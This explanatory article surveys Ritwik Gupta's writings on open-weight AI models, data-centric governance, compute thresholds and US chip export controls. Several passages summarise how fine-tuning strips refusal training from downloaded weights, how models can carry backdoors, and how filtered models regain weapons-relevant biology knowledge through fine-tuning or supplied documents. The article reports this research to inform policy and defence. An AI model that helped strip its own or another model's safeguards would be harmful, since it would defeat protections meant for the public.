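# Ritwik Gupta on open-weight AI models and US national security

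## Who Ritwik Gupta is and what the debate is about

Ritwik Gupta is a computer vision researcher who also writes about how the United States should govern artificial intelligence. In papers and articles with colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, he argues that the danger of an AI system depends more on the data it has been exposed to and how people use it than on the model's size or the computing power devoted to it. He and these co-authors think the United States should not try to control the spread of AI software, and they have come to doubt that its controls on AI chips achieve much.

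Those views bear on a dispute over open-weight AI models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the American and Chinese governments had both signaled plans to restrict these models. Gupta's main policy writings deal with chips, data and software in general and mention the release of weights only briefly, so their implications for open-weight models must partly be inferred.

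### What a developer releases with the weights

A machine learning model turns an input, such as a question or a photograph, into an output through a long calculation that contains adjustable numbers. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples, measures how far each output is from the wanted one, and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. The final numbers are the model's weights, also called parameters, which "encode what a trained model has learned" (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*). *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues 2024) traces the field's growth from simple regressions with two parameters to neural networks with trillions. The weights no longer change in ordinary use, so anyone who has the weights file and a program to run it has the model.

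With a closed model, that file stays on the developer's servers. A customer types a question into a website, and the company's machines run the model and send back only the answer. The company can keep records, refuse a request or cut a customer off.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, whether or not its training data and code are public. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives Llama, Mistral and Qwen as examples and OpenAI's GPT-4 as a closed counterpart. The largest open-weight models run only on expensive clusters of chips, so not everyone can run them, but a government, a company or a well-funded criminal group can buy or rent the chips.

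With fully open-source AI, the developer also publishes the training data and code, so an outsider could in principle rebuild the model from scratch. Gupta and co-authors observed in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* (2024) that Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma, both commonly called open, come without their training data. However, Gupta's own papers often use "open-source" for models that are only open-weight. In the data-centric paper, Gupta and colleagues write that the exact number of operations used to train an open-source model is by definition available, yet their table of models lists Mistral as open-source with its training details undisclosed.

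A user who has the weights can also change them through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, for instance to make an image generator work in one artistic style. Fine-tuning usually costs a tiny fraction of what the original training did. It can also remove safeguards. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, but the effect of that training is stored in the weights, so a user with suitable examples can often train the refusals away. Filters on a company's own servers don't help, because they don't apply when a user runs the model elsewhere.

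A developer also cannot withdraw an open-weight model after release, as it can a closed one. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department placed export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two closed models from the American company Anthropic, and both went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. On July 27, the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model as downloadable files. If Moonshot deleted those files, every copy already made would still work. It could publish a safer version, but it could not make anyone install it.

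### The security question

AI is dual-use, meaning it has civilian uses as well as military or harmful ones. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) gives the example of a model that detects illegal fishing vessels but can identify military vessels equally well. Gupta co-authored the fishing-vessel research that the paper cites. In US policy, the term also has a second, less clear meaning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI referred to "dual-use foundation models", and the data-centric paper notes that the order's definition fits what others call general-purpose models.

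The case for restricting open weights begins with the fact that a foreign military or a ransomware gang can download the same file as a university. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, warned in its report on open models that they could harm national security, safety and privacy through deliberate misuse or a lack of clear accountability.

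The harm that one more release adds, usually called marginal risk, depends on what these actors can already do. *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race*, an article on the law and policy site Just Security, considers this risk separately for different actors. China may already have powerful closed models, so another American release could make little difference to it, while smaller and non-state groups may rely more on what they can get for free. The marginal risk would be greater if a model let people design biological weapons who could not do so before.

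Downloading a model can also put the user at risk, because the model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behavior that its maker can trigger later. Just Security cites reports that 10 percent of US businesses using open-source AI tools had found malicious code in their systems. That figure covers open-source AI tools in general and does not establish that the code came from model weights.

Defenders can download the same file too. Microsoft (2026) argued in an August 2026 open letter that security teams facing attackers with advanced AI need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. It added that closed models can also be breached, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. The NTIA listed privacy among the benefits because users who run a model locally need not share data with a third party. That would matter to an allied defense ministry or a hospital, for example.

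Open weights let researchers do some work that is impossible through a chat window, such as tracing how a model arrives at an answer. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that require access to the weights. This is good evidence that scientists use open weights, but it doesn't show how much of the work needed the most capable models, which raise the greatest security concerns.

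A model's weights are billions of numbers that people can't read as they would program code, and they come with no record of the training data. An outsider can test how the model behaves, retrain it and study its internal workings, but can't tell just by reading the weights whether someone has planted a backdoor.

### Export controls

Export controls are US rules that require a license to send listed goods, software or technology to restricted destinations. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the ones that matter for AI. The AI controls began in October 2022, when the department restricted exports to China of chips above set levels of processing power and data-transfer speed. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) describe the aim as slowing China's military modernization by limiting access to the hardware behind advanced AI. According to the American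 Action Forum, a policy institute, the controls have since grown to cover remote cloud computing, which lets foreign customers use advanced chips without importing them.

In January 2025, the Biden administration extended the controls to the weights of the most advanced models through its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Just Security points out that the framework covered only closed weights. Within four months, under President Trump, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the June 2026 order against Anthropic's two models was the first time the government had treated a frontier AI model itself as a controlled item. The government later removed those controls as well.

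This system works badly for open weights because anyone can download them from a public website, whereas chips are sold to named buyers. A developer who had to check the identity of every downloader would no longer be publishing the model in any useful sense.

### Gupta's career

Gupta earned a bachelor's degree from the University of Pittsburgh in 2017 and a PhD from Berkeley in 2025, according to the University of Maryland faculty page *Ritwik Gupta*. Gupta previously led a lab at Carnegie Mellon University on AI for humanitarian assistance and disaster response. Gupta's technical research concerns computer vision in chaotic settings. Responders used it to assess building damage after the 2023 Turkey-Syria earthquake, and authorities have used it to find people engaged in illegal activity at sea.

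Gupta was a doctoral student in the Berkeley AI Research Lab and, by September 2023, also a fellow of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, the policy group where most of Gupta's co-authored work on export controls began. Gupta also held government roles during this period, serving in 2023 as Deputy Technical Director for Autonomy at the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces. By February 2025 Gupta was Technical Director for Autonomy, and the Lawfare author page for Gupta also listed a position as adviser on AI and AI policy at the FBI.

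On February 26, 2026, the University of Maryland (2026) announced that Gupta, then a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley, would join its computer science department as an assistant professor that summer. The department's page lists July 2026 as the start date. If that schedule held, the Maryland professorship is now Gupta's main post and the Berkeley research job is over, though Maryland still describes Gupta as a fellow of the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab. The Defense Innovation Unit role was current in early 2026. The FBI role has probably ended, but the evidence is thin. The best available source is a third-party staff profile, The Org's *Ritwik Gupta*, which lists the role among past positions.

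Gupta's views are not the official position of the Defense Department or the US government, according to his Tech Policy Press biography, *Ritwik Gupta*. However, the acknowledgments in two of the 2024 papers list the Defense Department among the authors' possible funders, along with the National Science Foundation, Founders Pledge, the Ford Foundation and an industry alliance program at the Berkeley AI Research Lab.

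### The writings

Gupta makes his argument across six co-written works. His two recurring co-authors are Andrew Reddie, a Berkeley public policy professor who founded the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, and Leah Walker, a researcher there.

- September 2023: Gupta and Reddie (2023), in *Accelerating the Evolution of AI Export Controls*, supported chip controls as a "moat" around the American lead and asked the Commerce Department to tighten them.
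- May 2024: In *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, Gupta and co-authors trained a model on Zhousidun, a Chinese-origin dataset of warship images, to estimate what a competitor could do with it.
- September 2024: In *Data-Centric AI Governance*, Gupta and colleagues (Walker, Rodolfo Corona, Stephanie Fu, Suzanne Petryk, Janet Napolitano, Trevor Darrell and Reddie) proposed that regulators look at the data a model is exposed to along with the model.
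- November 2024: In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta and colleagues (Walker and Reddie) argued that Chinese companies were getting around the chip controls, and advised against controls on AI software.
- February 2025: Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, opposed a Senate bill to cut American AI ties with China, partly because it would treat publicly shared code as an export.
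- January 2026: In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie argued that the computing power used to train a model is a poor measure of its danger, and that the government should test what systems can do.

Gupta was willing to sign the joint papers, but they do not show who wrote which sentence or whether Gupta would make every point the same way alone. This caution applies most to the data-centric paper, whose eight authors include Napolitano, a former US secretary of homeland security, and Darrell, a senior computer vision researcher. When a claim recurs in several papers over several years, as the doubts about computing power do, it is fair to treat it as Gupta's own considered view. Gupta's position on chip controls has been less consistent. Gupta and Reddie defended the controls in 2023, but fourteen months later they put the word "futility" in a subtitle.

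## Why Gupta places the risk in data and use, not in the model alone

Most rules for advanced AI start by singling out large models, usually by their number of parameters or their training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train them. In *Data-Centric AI Governance* (September 2024), Gupta and colleagues argue that this is the wrong place to start. They write that a model's capability does not strictly follow its size or training compute, but also depends on the data used to train it and the data it is given in use. A capable model, they argue, does no harm until someone combines it with specific data for a harmful purpose. If they are right, a rule aimed at large models will burden harmless ones while missing smaller models that are dangerous.

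They define data broadly, as "any information a model is exposed to". This includes training text, a user's prompt and any database the model can search. The broad definition matters for open-weight models because a developer cannot control what data people give a model after downloading it.

### Size and compute as measures of capability

The paper's main evidence on size compares two models at image segmentation, the task of marking which parts of a picture belong to which object. UniLSeg, from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and the University of Hong Kong, has 170 million parameters. Google's PaliGemma has 3 billion, about 18 times as many. On a common benchmark called RefCOCO, UniLSeg scored 81.7 and PaliGemma 73.4. The score measures how well the model's outline of an object matches the correct one: the area where the two overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over the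 test and multiplied by 100. (A caption in the paper gives the gap as 9.4 points, but these scores differ by 8.3.)

This is weak evidence about general models. UniLSeg is a segmentation model, whereas PaliGemma also captions pictures and answers questions about them. A specialized model should do better at its own task, and the result doesn't suggest that a model of 170 million parameters could also write software or explain a laboratory procedure. The comparison also concerns parameters, whereas the main legal thresholds count training compute. It does show that a small model can be the better tool when the danger lies in one well-defined task, such as finding targets in images.

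Gupta and colleagues have some evidence from language models too. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, they show that larger open models do not always beat smaller ones. They also cite a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that overtook GPT-3.5 at answering questions after fine-tuning on how to use retrieved documents. But they acknowledge the research on scaling laws, which finds that within one family of models, performance improves predictably with parameters, data and compute. Training compute also already reflects the amount of data. A common rule of thumb for language models is

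compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where a token is a word or a piece of one. So a compute threshold does count the volume of data. It leaves out what the data contains.

The argument from efficiency is stronger. In less than a year, researchers raised accuracy on the ImageNet image-classification test from 81.8 to 84.4 percent while cutting the operations needed to process one image by 42 percent, from 17.6 to 10.2 billion. The compute needed for training falls in proportion if the rest of the procedure stays the same. With such gains, a model just under a fixed threshold will be more capable each year.

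### Compute thresholds as a first filter

President Biden's 2023 executive order set a compute threshold of 10^26 operations, and the EU's AI Act set one of 10^25. Gupta and colleagues call the American threshold arbitrary. None of the models whose compute they listed in 2024 reached it. Google's Gemini 1.5 used the most, an estimated 5 × 10^25 operations.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, had answered much of this four months earlier. They agree that compute is a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk, and that some low-compute models could be dangerous. They defend it only as an initial filter. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model yet to test, and a cloud provider can verify the figure. Cutting compute to stay under the threshold generally makes the model worse. Once a model crosses the threshold,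 evaluations of what it can do should determine which safeguards it needs.

That is a good reply to the complaint about harmless large models, because crossing the threshold brings paperwork and testing rather than a ban. It is a weaker reply to concerns about dangerous small models, which don't trigger the testing. Heim and Koessler leave such models partly to other kinds of AI regulation.

Current law mostly follows their advice. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, but California and New York kept its threshold of 10^26 operations. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the California law covers foundation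 models trained with more than that amount, including later fine-tuning, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

A capable small model can also fall outside the New York law. An early New York State Senate bill text covered any smaller model trained to mimic a frontier model, a technique called knowledge distillation. The final version left distilled models out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. California lawmakers likewise excluded foundation models below the threshold, though a California State Assembly committee analysis describes a yearly state report that will recommend changes to the law's scope. Both laws also apply only to foundation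 models, which New York defines as trained on broad data and designed for general output, so a ship detector would be exempt however much compute it used.

### The warship dataset

Gupta and co-authors made their most concrete case for the importance of data in May 2024, when they built a ship detector for their study of the Zhousidun dataset. The dataset holds 608 images of American and allied warships. Someone had drawn boxes around the radars and missile launchers of the Aegis combat system, whereas most academic work only tries to detect whole ships. The team trained YOLOv8, a widely used detector that anyone can download, on 557 of the images using ten Nvidia P100 chips, which date from 2016. They tested it on the remaining 51 images, and then on computer-generated views of a single destroyer at sea.

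The main score, mean average precision, runs from 0 to 1. It combines recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds, with precision, the share of its detections that are right.

| Test images | Mean average precision | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's own test images | 0.926 | not given | not given |
| Synthetic scenes, all angles | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic scenes, oblique angles | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
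| Synthetic scenes, satellite-like angles | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.92 |

The detector found fewer than one in five ship components when viewing them from nearly overhead, although it was usually right when it flagged something. The 0.926 score comes from a few dozen images gathered from the same kinds of websites as the training set. It is also the best score reached at any point in the training run, so it may overstate the model's performance.

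The study supports the view that public models are good enough to start with and that suitable data is the scarce input. *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities* explains that academics, companies and governments all draw on the same published methods, so data increasingly sets their systems apart. The authors expect that adding a small set of real images would make their weak detector powerful, but they did not try it. They also did not compare different detectors, so the experiment can't show how much of the result came from the data and how much from the model.

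It does not show that China has a usable targeting system. The authors doubt that any military would field a model that performs like theirs. They also don't know who made the dataset. The name of the account that posted it points to ShanghaiTech University, but they say the creator could have been a university researcher, a navy computer scientist or a student hoping to impress employers.

For general models, the importance of good data is less clear. Gupta and colleagues argue that once a model is large enough, improving its data can help more than making it bigger. But *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that sufficiently large and well-trained language models tolerate low-quality text and even benefit from it. That result is about the quality of the text, though, and a model's training data may still leave out a particular subject. Gupta and colleagues imagine a model with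 trillions of parameters trained only on Shakespeare, which might never be able to reason about chemical weapons.

### Retrieval, derivation and marginal risk

The paper distinguishes two ways a model can turn data into something dangerous. One is retrieval, which means finding and returning information already in the data. The model may have memorized the information in training, which happens most with unusual or duplicated items, or it may look it up in a database when it is used. In one experiment the paper cites, researchers got ChatGPT to reproduce personal information about dozens of people from its training data.

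Derivation means combining separate pieces of data into something that none of them contains. For example, a system given introductory physics and chemistry textbooks might combine ideas from both to produce toy rocket instructions that neither book contains. Gupta and colleagues consider derivation harder to measure and possibly the greater concern. It is also harder to prevent, because a developer can search a dataset for credit card numbers but not for instructions that the dataset doesn't contain.

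They also want any talk of harm to consider marginal risk, by comparing a new model with search engines and older statistical software. For example, the common worry that AI will help design biological agents should take into account that chemists have used computers to discover drugs since the 1980s.

That is the right comparison, but the drug example isn't enough to determine the result. Computational drug discovery took trained chemists. A chatbot might add little to what they can do but help an untrained person a great deal, and testing this requires comparing people who have the model with people who don't. In the same paper, Gupta and colleagues warn that models able to search new data could drastically lower the barrier to finding and exploiting dangerous information. If so, the marginal risk could be large even when every fact is already public.

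### What the paper proposes

The first proposal is to use existing laws. Governments already regulate personal information, child sexual abuse material and classified documents, and a model is very unlikely to produce a specific person's social security number if it was never trained on it. This approach works for data that the law already restricts, but not for a virology paper in an open journal.

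Developers can then filter out risky material before training. They can block listed websites and keywords, which is crude, or have another model judge each item, which handles context better but still makes mistakes. Gupta and colleagues also want datasets to come with standard documentation that records where the contents came from and ranks any risky information, so that an evaluator could estimate what a model might retrieve or derive.

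The authors propose a test based on fluency and correctness. In early training, a language model learns grammar and a vision model learns what a plausible detection looks like. The authors suppose that increasing a model's size helps most at this stage. Once the model is fluent, they expect it to become "data-bound", meaning that better data improves its answers more than greater size does. If evaluators could plot a model's fluency and correctness on a risky task, its developer would know whether to shrink the model or prune its data.

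The authors describe this framework as under development and report no results from it. In their own example, a model that answers "rock, water" when asked what Saturn's rings consist of would get a poor mark next to one that writes full sentences about particles of ice and rock, even though the short answer is more or less right. The authors concede that the two qualities are partly dependent, which makes it hard to tell when a model needs more data rather than greater size.

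### Adding the data back

The hardest objection to answer follows from the paper's own reasoning. If data makes a model dangerous, anyone who downloads the weights can supply the data the developer left out. Several teams have since measured how difficult that is.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. By the rule of thumb above, that took about 2.3 × 10^22 operations per model, less than 1/400 of the EU's threshold. The team trained one model on all the data. For the others, they removed text that could teach biology relevant to weapons. A program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a blocklist, and in one version of the filter, a small classifier then selected which flagged documents to keep. The strictest filter removed 8.42 percent of the documents from the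 main training stage.

The team tested the models on questions about weapons-related biology that are harmless in themselves. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered ones did no better than chance. Filtering caused no measurable loss in unrelated subjects. The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on the kind of text the filter had removed, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Safeguards that developers add after training usually fail within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted the attack more than ten times as long as the best of these safeguards.

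However, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack costs only about $50 in chip time if the attacker already has a suitable dataset. O'Brien and colleagues admit that anyone able to run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands. They have more hope that the data will be hard to get. The test questions and datasets they relied on cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

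An attacker may not need to fine-tune. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a paper's abstract along with the question, the models answered well. This is the retrieval from new data that Gupta and colleagues describe. A method called circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, reduced the problem, but no defense O'Brien and colleagues tried worked against fine-tuning combined with supplied documents. They add that a model may offer limited help in such cases, since a person with the same search tool could read the document directly.

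Later studies made filtering more precise. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a safe stand-in for dangerous knowledge and removed individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Removing whole documents was less effective, matching an ordinary model trained with about 1/30 of the compute. Both kinds of filtering worked better as models grew.

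Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, went further and periodically trained their models to get worse at predicting medical text, while ordinary training continued on filtered data. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to match an unfiltered one. With document filtering alone, a model of about 1 billion parameters needed 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of one book. With their method it needed 2.09 million, about 20 times as many. That is still only about 1.5 million words of medical papers, which anyone can download.

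These token counts don't contradict the 300 million in *Deep Ignorance*, because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a small model predicts medical papers, while O'Brien and colleagues measured whether a larger model could answer specialist questions.

Filtering training data works least well in fields where the data is already public. Maiwald and colleagues trained protein models on amino-acid sequences, leaving out all viral proteins. Filtering made the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins but barely changed its performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance for less than $80. The researchers conclude that controlling access to the models themselves or to the data needed to retrain them may be necessary.

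Controlling that data is closer to Gupta's program than a developer's filter is, because the restriction still applies to the data after the weights are public. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five levels of control. Most biological data would stay at level 0, with no restrictions. Level 4 would cover data about changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more harmful or better at evading immunity. For especially sensitive data, approved scientists would run their code inside a secure facility and take out only checked results. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that such controls would make open release of models less worrying. However, their plan covers newly created data, so the viral sequences already online would remain there. They also acknowledge that some models predict from sequences alone how well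 a virus will thrive, without the experimental data that the upper levels protect.

### The two assumptions

Gupta and colleagues state two assumptions and say that the work needs revisiting if later developments invalidate them. One is that no powerful model can reason without having memorized some data. The other is that dataset distillation, the search for ways to teach a model a task from far fewer examples, remains "over the horizon". The New York bill refers to knowledge distillation, a different technique that makes a smaller model.

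The assumption about memorization still holds, because every powerful model learns from enormous amounts of data, but it is too weak to support the policy. Filtering also requires that a model cannot work out the missing knowledge from the remaining data, which becomes less likely as models get better at derivation. In 2024, the paper's best examples of derivation were code in rare programming languages and olympiad geometry proofs, and it described language models' research ideas as lacking diversity. Models now produce new results in research mathematics, and removing knowledge from the training data is a weaker safeguard when a model can find answers that nobody had written down.

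Evidence on this for dangerous subjects is thin. Maiwald and colleagues found that their protein models mostly failed to transfer skill from the permitted families to the missing ones. Yet fine-tuning a filtered model only on mutation experiments with non-viral proteins closed 63 percent of its original gap on one set of viral tests and 33 percent on another. Filtering may be even harder for software. The data-centric paper gives the example of a model that reads a description of a security flaw and writes code to exploit it. That skill comes largely from ordinary programming, so a developer could hardly filter it out without making the model bad at programming.

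The assumption about dataset distillation matters because data controls work best when an attacker needs a lot of data. Glarou and Jaggi did not study dataset distillation, but a filtered model that recovers after training on the equivalent of one book raises the same problem. It isn't clear whether larger models will need more or less data to recover. Rathi and Radford found that larger models needed fewer examples as a share of their original training, while Maiwald and colleagues found that they needed more. Neither team tested a model above 3 billion parameters, and the models in *Deep Ignorance* had 6.9 billion, so none of these experiments shows how well filtering would work in the most capable open-weight models.

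## Why Gupta opposes controls on AI software and doubts controls on chips

If the right data can make a small model dangerous, limits on large models, or on the chips that train them, will miss part of the danger. In *Whack-a-Chip* (November 2024), Gupta, Leah Walker and Andrew Reddie advised against controls on AI software, which they thought would hamper useful models and might violate the Constitution. They also argued that chip controls were failing, though Gupta and Reddie had asked the government to tighten those controls only a year earlier. In January 2026, however, Gupta and Reddie proposed a testing system that could lead to controls on software as well as hardware.

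### From closing gaps to "whack-a-mole"

In September 2023, Gupta and Reddie thought chips were the right thing to control because very few companies could make advanced ones, while AI models already circulated freely online. They compared China's talent and resources to fuel and American chips to engines, which the United States could withhold. They found it hard to imagine Chinese investment in advanced AI chips paying off in less than a decade.

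They argued that the rules had a gap. The October 2022 controls applied to chips that could both perform a great deal of arithmetic and exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. (The article presents these as alternatives, but the rule required both.) Fast data exchange matters for large language models because developers have to split them across many chips. But the WSE-2, made by the American company Cerebras, is a single chip the size of a whole silicon wafer. It has 123 times as many cores as Nvidia's A100 and 40 gigabytes of fast memory on the chip itself, so a model that fits on it has little need for other chips. Cerebras could therefore export the WSE-2 without a license, even though it suits convolutional networks, which are widely used to detect objects in images.

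Gupta and Reddie recommended that the Commerce Department set thresholds with particular kinds of model in mind, update the numbers every two years, and reconsider what the thresholds measure every five. The department tightened the rules the next month, and the new rules covered wafer-sized chips.

By November 2024, Gupta and his colleagues, including Walker, no longer thought such fixes to the chip controls could work. They describe a "whack-a-mole" cycle in which the government sets a limit and manufacturers design a chip that falls just below it. When the 2023 rules blocked Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, Nvidia made a slightly weaker version for China, where the market for gaming hardware was worth about $33 billion. Chinese companies also stockpiled chips before new rules arrived, bought them through subsidiaries or on the black market, and rented them from cloud companies. Huawei was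 also making more of its own chips. Gupta and his colleagues now thought Chinese chips might eventually match American ones, though software was the biggest obstacle.

### The evidence from Tencent

The paper's main case is Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024 along with its weights and training code. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which saves computation by using only some of its many smaller networks for each piece of text. According to Tencent's documentation, the company trained it on Nvidia's H20 chip, which Nvidia designed to comply with the controls. The model did well on standard tests against Llama 3.1, Mixtral and DeepSeek-V2. Those are all open-weight models, so the comparison doesn't show that Tencent had caught up with the best closed American ones.

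Gupta and colleagues then asked whether an analyst could identify a company's chips if the company had not named them. They used the published code to rule out one group of chips after another:

- The code uses NCCL, an Nvidia library for passing data between chips. It doesn't work on chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival, so Tencent must have used Nvidia chips.
- It stores numbers in bfloat16, a compact 16-bit format. Nvidia has supported this format only since its Ampere generation, which includes the A100, so older chips drop out.
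- It turns on GPUDirect RDMA, which lets chips share memory directly without going through the computer's main processor. Nvidia offers this only on data-center chips, so gaming cards drop out too.

The code can't narrow the list further, and the remaining chips include the restricted A100 and H100 as well as the permitted H20. An enforcement officer therefore can't use the method to determine whether a company used restricted hardware. The last step also depends on a limit that Nvidia imposes through software, and the paper reports that a startup had released drivers that unlocked a related kind of direct communication on the RTX 4090. Tencent could also have used different settings for the real training run than those in the published script.

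The researchers' own writing is better evidence of restricted chip use. On the code page for HunyuanDiT, an image generator Tencent released in May 2024, the team says it used A100s. A paper on GameGen-X, a video-game generator, reports the use of eight H100s. Gupta and colleagues think GameGen-X is a project Tencent had announced earlier, although the paper no longer mentions Tencent.

This evidence doesn't prove that Tencent bought chips illegally. Chinese companies could lawfully buy A100s before October 2022 and could use restricted chips through the cloud. The *Financial Times* found that iFlytek and SenseTime, two Chinese companies under US sanctions, had rented A100s that way. Eight H100s, which fit in a single server, are far too few to train a large language model. The paper's claim that Chinese labs build leading models with "exfiltrated chips" goes beyond its evidence, since the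 leading model it cites ran on chips that Nvidia was allowed to sell.

The investigation shows that American analysts can learn a lot from what Chinese companies publish. Gupta and colleagues recommend close monitoring of Chinese papers, code and weights to see which chips companies use and how they get more out of weak ones. This is a security benefit of open releases, though here the useful details came from the code and documentation, and analysts could not have identified the chip from the weights alone. The United States also can't count on Chinese companies continuing to publish so openly. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Xi Jinping called in July 2026 for China to encourage open source, but also to ensure that AI is secure and controllable. Webster thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two.

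### How weak the H20 is

Gupta and colleagues write that the H20 offers three-quarters of the H100's performance, citing a hardware news article whose headline gives the H20 "28% lower performance". Published specifications show a much larger gap in arithmetic speed, which most limits training. The table also includes the H200, which the United States later allowed Nvidia to sell in China.

| | H100 | H20 | H200 |
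|---|---|---|---|
| Peak 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations a second) | 989 | 148 | 989 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 80 | 96 | 141 |
| Memory speed (terabytes a second) | 3.35 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Score under US export rules | about 15,800 | about 2,400 | about 15,800 |

The last row uses the measure in the export rules, called total processing performance:

score = peak trillions of operations per second × bits per number

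For the H100, that is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Under the October 2023 rules, a data-center chip that scored 4,800 or more needed a license. A chip with three-quarters of the H100's arithmetic speed would have scored almost 12,000, so Nvidia could not have sold it in China without a license.

The H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's peak arithmetic performance, but it does better on memory. Memory matters more for running a finished model than for training one, so the gap between the chips is smaller for some uses.

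Tencent's result is more impressive if its chips were that slow. But the controls also hindered Tencent more than the paper suggests, because it would need nearly seven H20s to match the peak arithmetic speed of one H100. The paper doesn't estimate how many chips Tencent used or what the training cost. It therefore shows that Tencent could train a strong model despite the controls, but not whether the controls slowed it down.

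The paper attributes Tencent's success to better software. For example, training with bfloat16 can be up to 2.5 times as fast as training with 32-bit numbers, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed library splits a model across many chips with little wasted time. However, American companies can use these methods too, and Americans invented several of them. Efficient software reduces the computing power everyone needs to reach a given level of capability, so a company with more chips can still do more.

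### The dispute after DeepSeek

The argument drew much more attention in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on difficult mathematics, science and programming tests. Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent in a day. Gupta and Reddie later cited R1, along with Hunyuan-Large, as proof that Chinese companies could train leading models on chips that complied with the rules.

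Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means—and What It Doesn’t*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same chips, arguing that DeepSeek succeeded because the government had set the 2022 thresholds badly and that better ones might still work. DeepSeek had acquired many A800s and H800s, which Nvidia designed to stay under those thresholds and which performed almost as well as the A100 and H100. The government fixed the thresholds in 2023. That year, Gupta and Reddie had described the A800 as having only a fraction of the A100's power, which made the original rules look stricter than they were. Hunyuan-Large is better evidence for Gupta's view than R1 is, because the H20 really was much slower.

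Ball also thinks people misunderstood the purpose of the controls. In his view, a country gains economic and military power from running AI for millions of people, which takes enormous numbers of chips, and the controls should be judged by whether they deny China that capacity. They were never likely to stop one Chinese company from reaching a particular test score. The method behind R1 was an algorithm, which capable researchers can discover for themselves, and DeepSeek had probably trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. The widely reported training cost of $5.5 million was for V3, the model R1 was built on, and excluded chips, the data center and staff.

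This is a good reply to the claim that the controls are futile, but it doesn't address all of Gupta's concerns. Limiting China's total computing power would make it harder to run AI across an economy or to use thousands of AI agents in a cyberattack. It would do little to stop the use of a small ship-targeting model, or to stop a criminal group from downloading a capable model and renting enough chips to run it.

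Ball thought the gap between American and Chinese AI could widen as newer Nvidia chips came into use. So far the evidence is against that. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that, in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. But this estimate doesn't show how far behind China would be without the controls, or how many copies of its models it can run. Just Security takes a position between Gupta's and Ball's, arguing that export controls may delay China but can no longer determine who leads.

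The controls are also hard to evaluate because the government kept changing them. In April 2025 it stopped H20 sales by requiring a license, and that summer it let them resume in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December 2025 it approved sales of the far more powerful H200 to selected Chinese customers, again for a share of the revenue. Gupta and Reddie blame these changes on the lack of an agreed definition of the harm the controls should prevent. Without one, they argue, officials could move the threshold for commercial reasons and still call it security. That is a fair criticism of how the government made its decisions, but it doesn't show that chip controls can't work, since the H200 reached China because the government allowed the sales, not because someone got around the rules.

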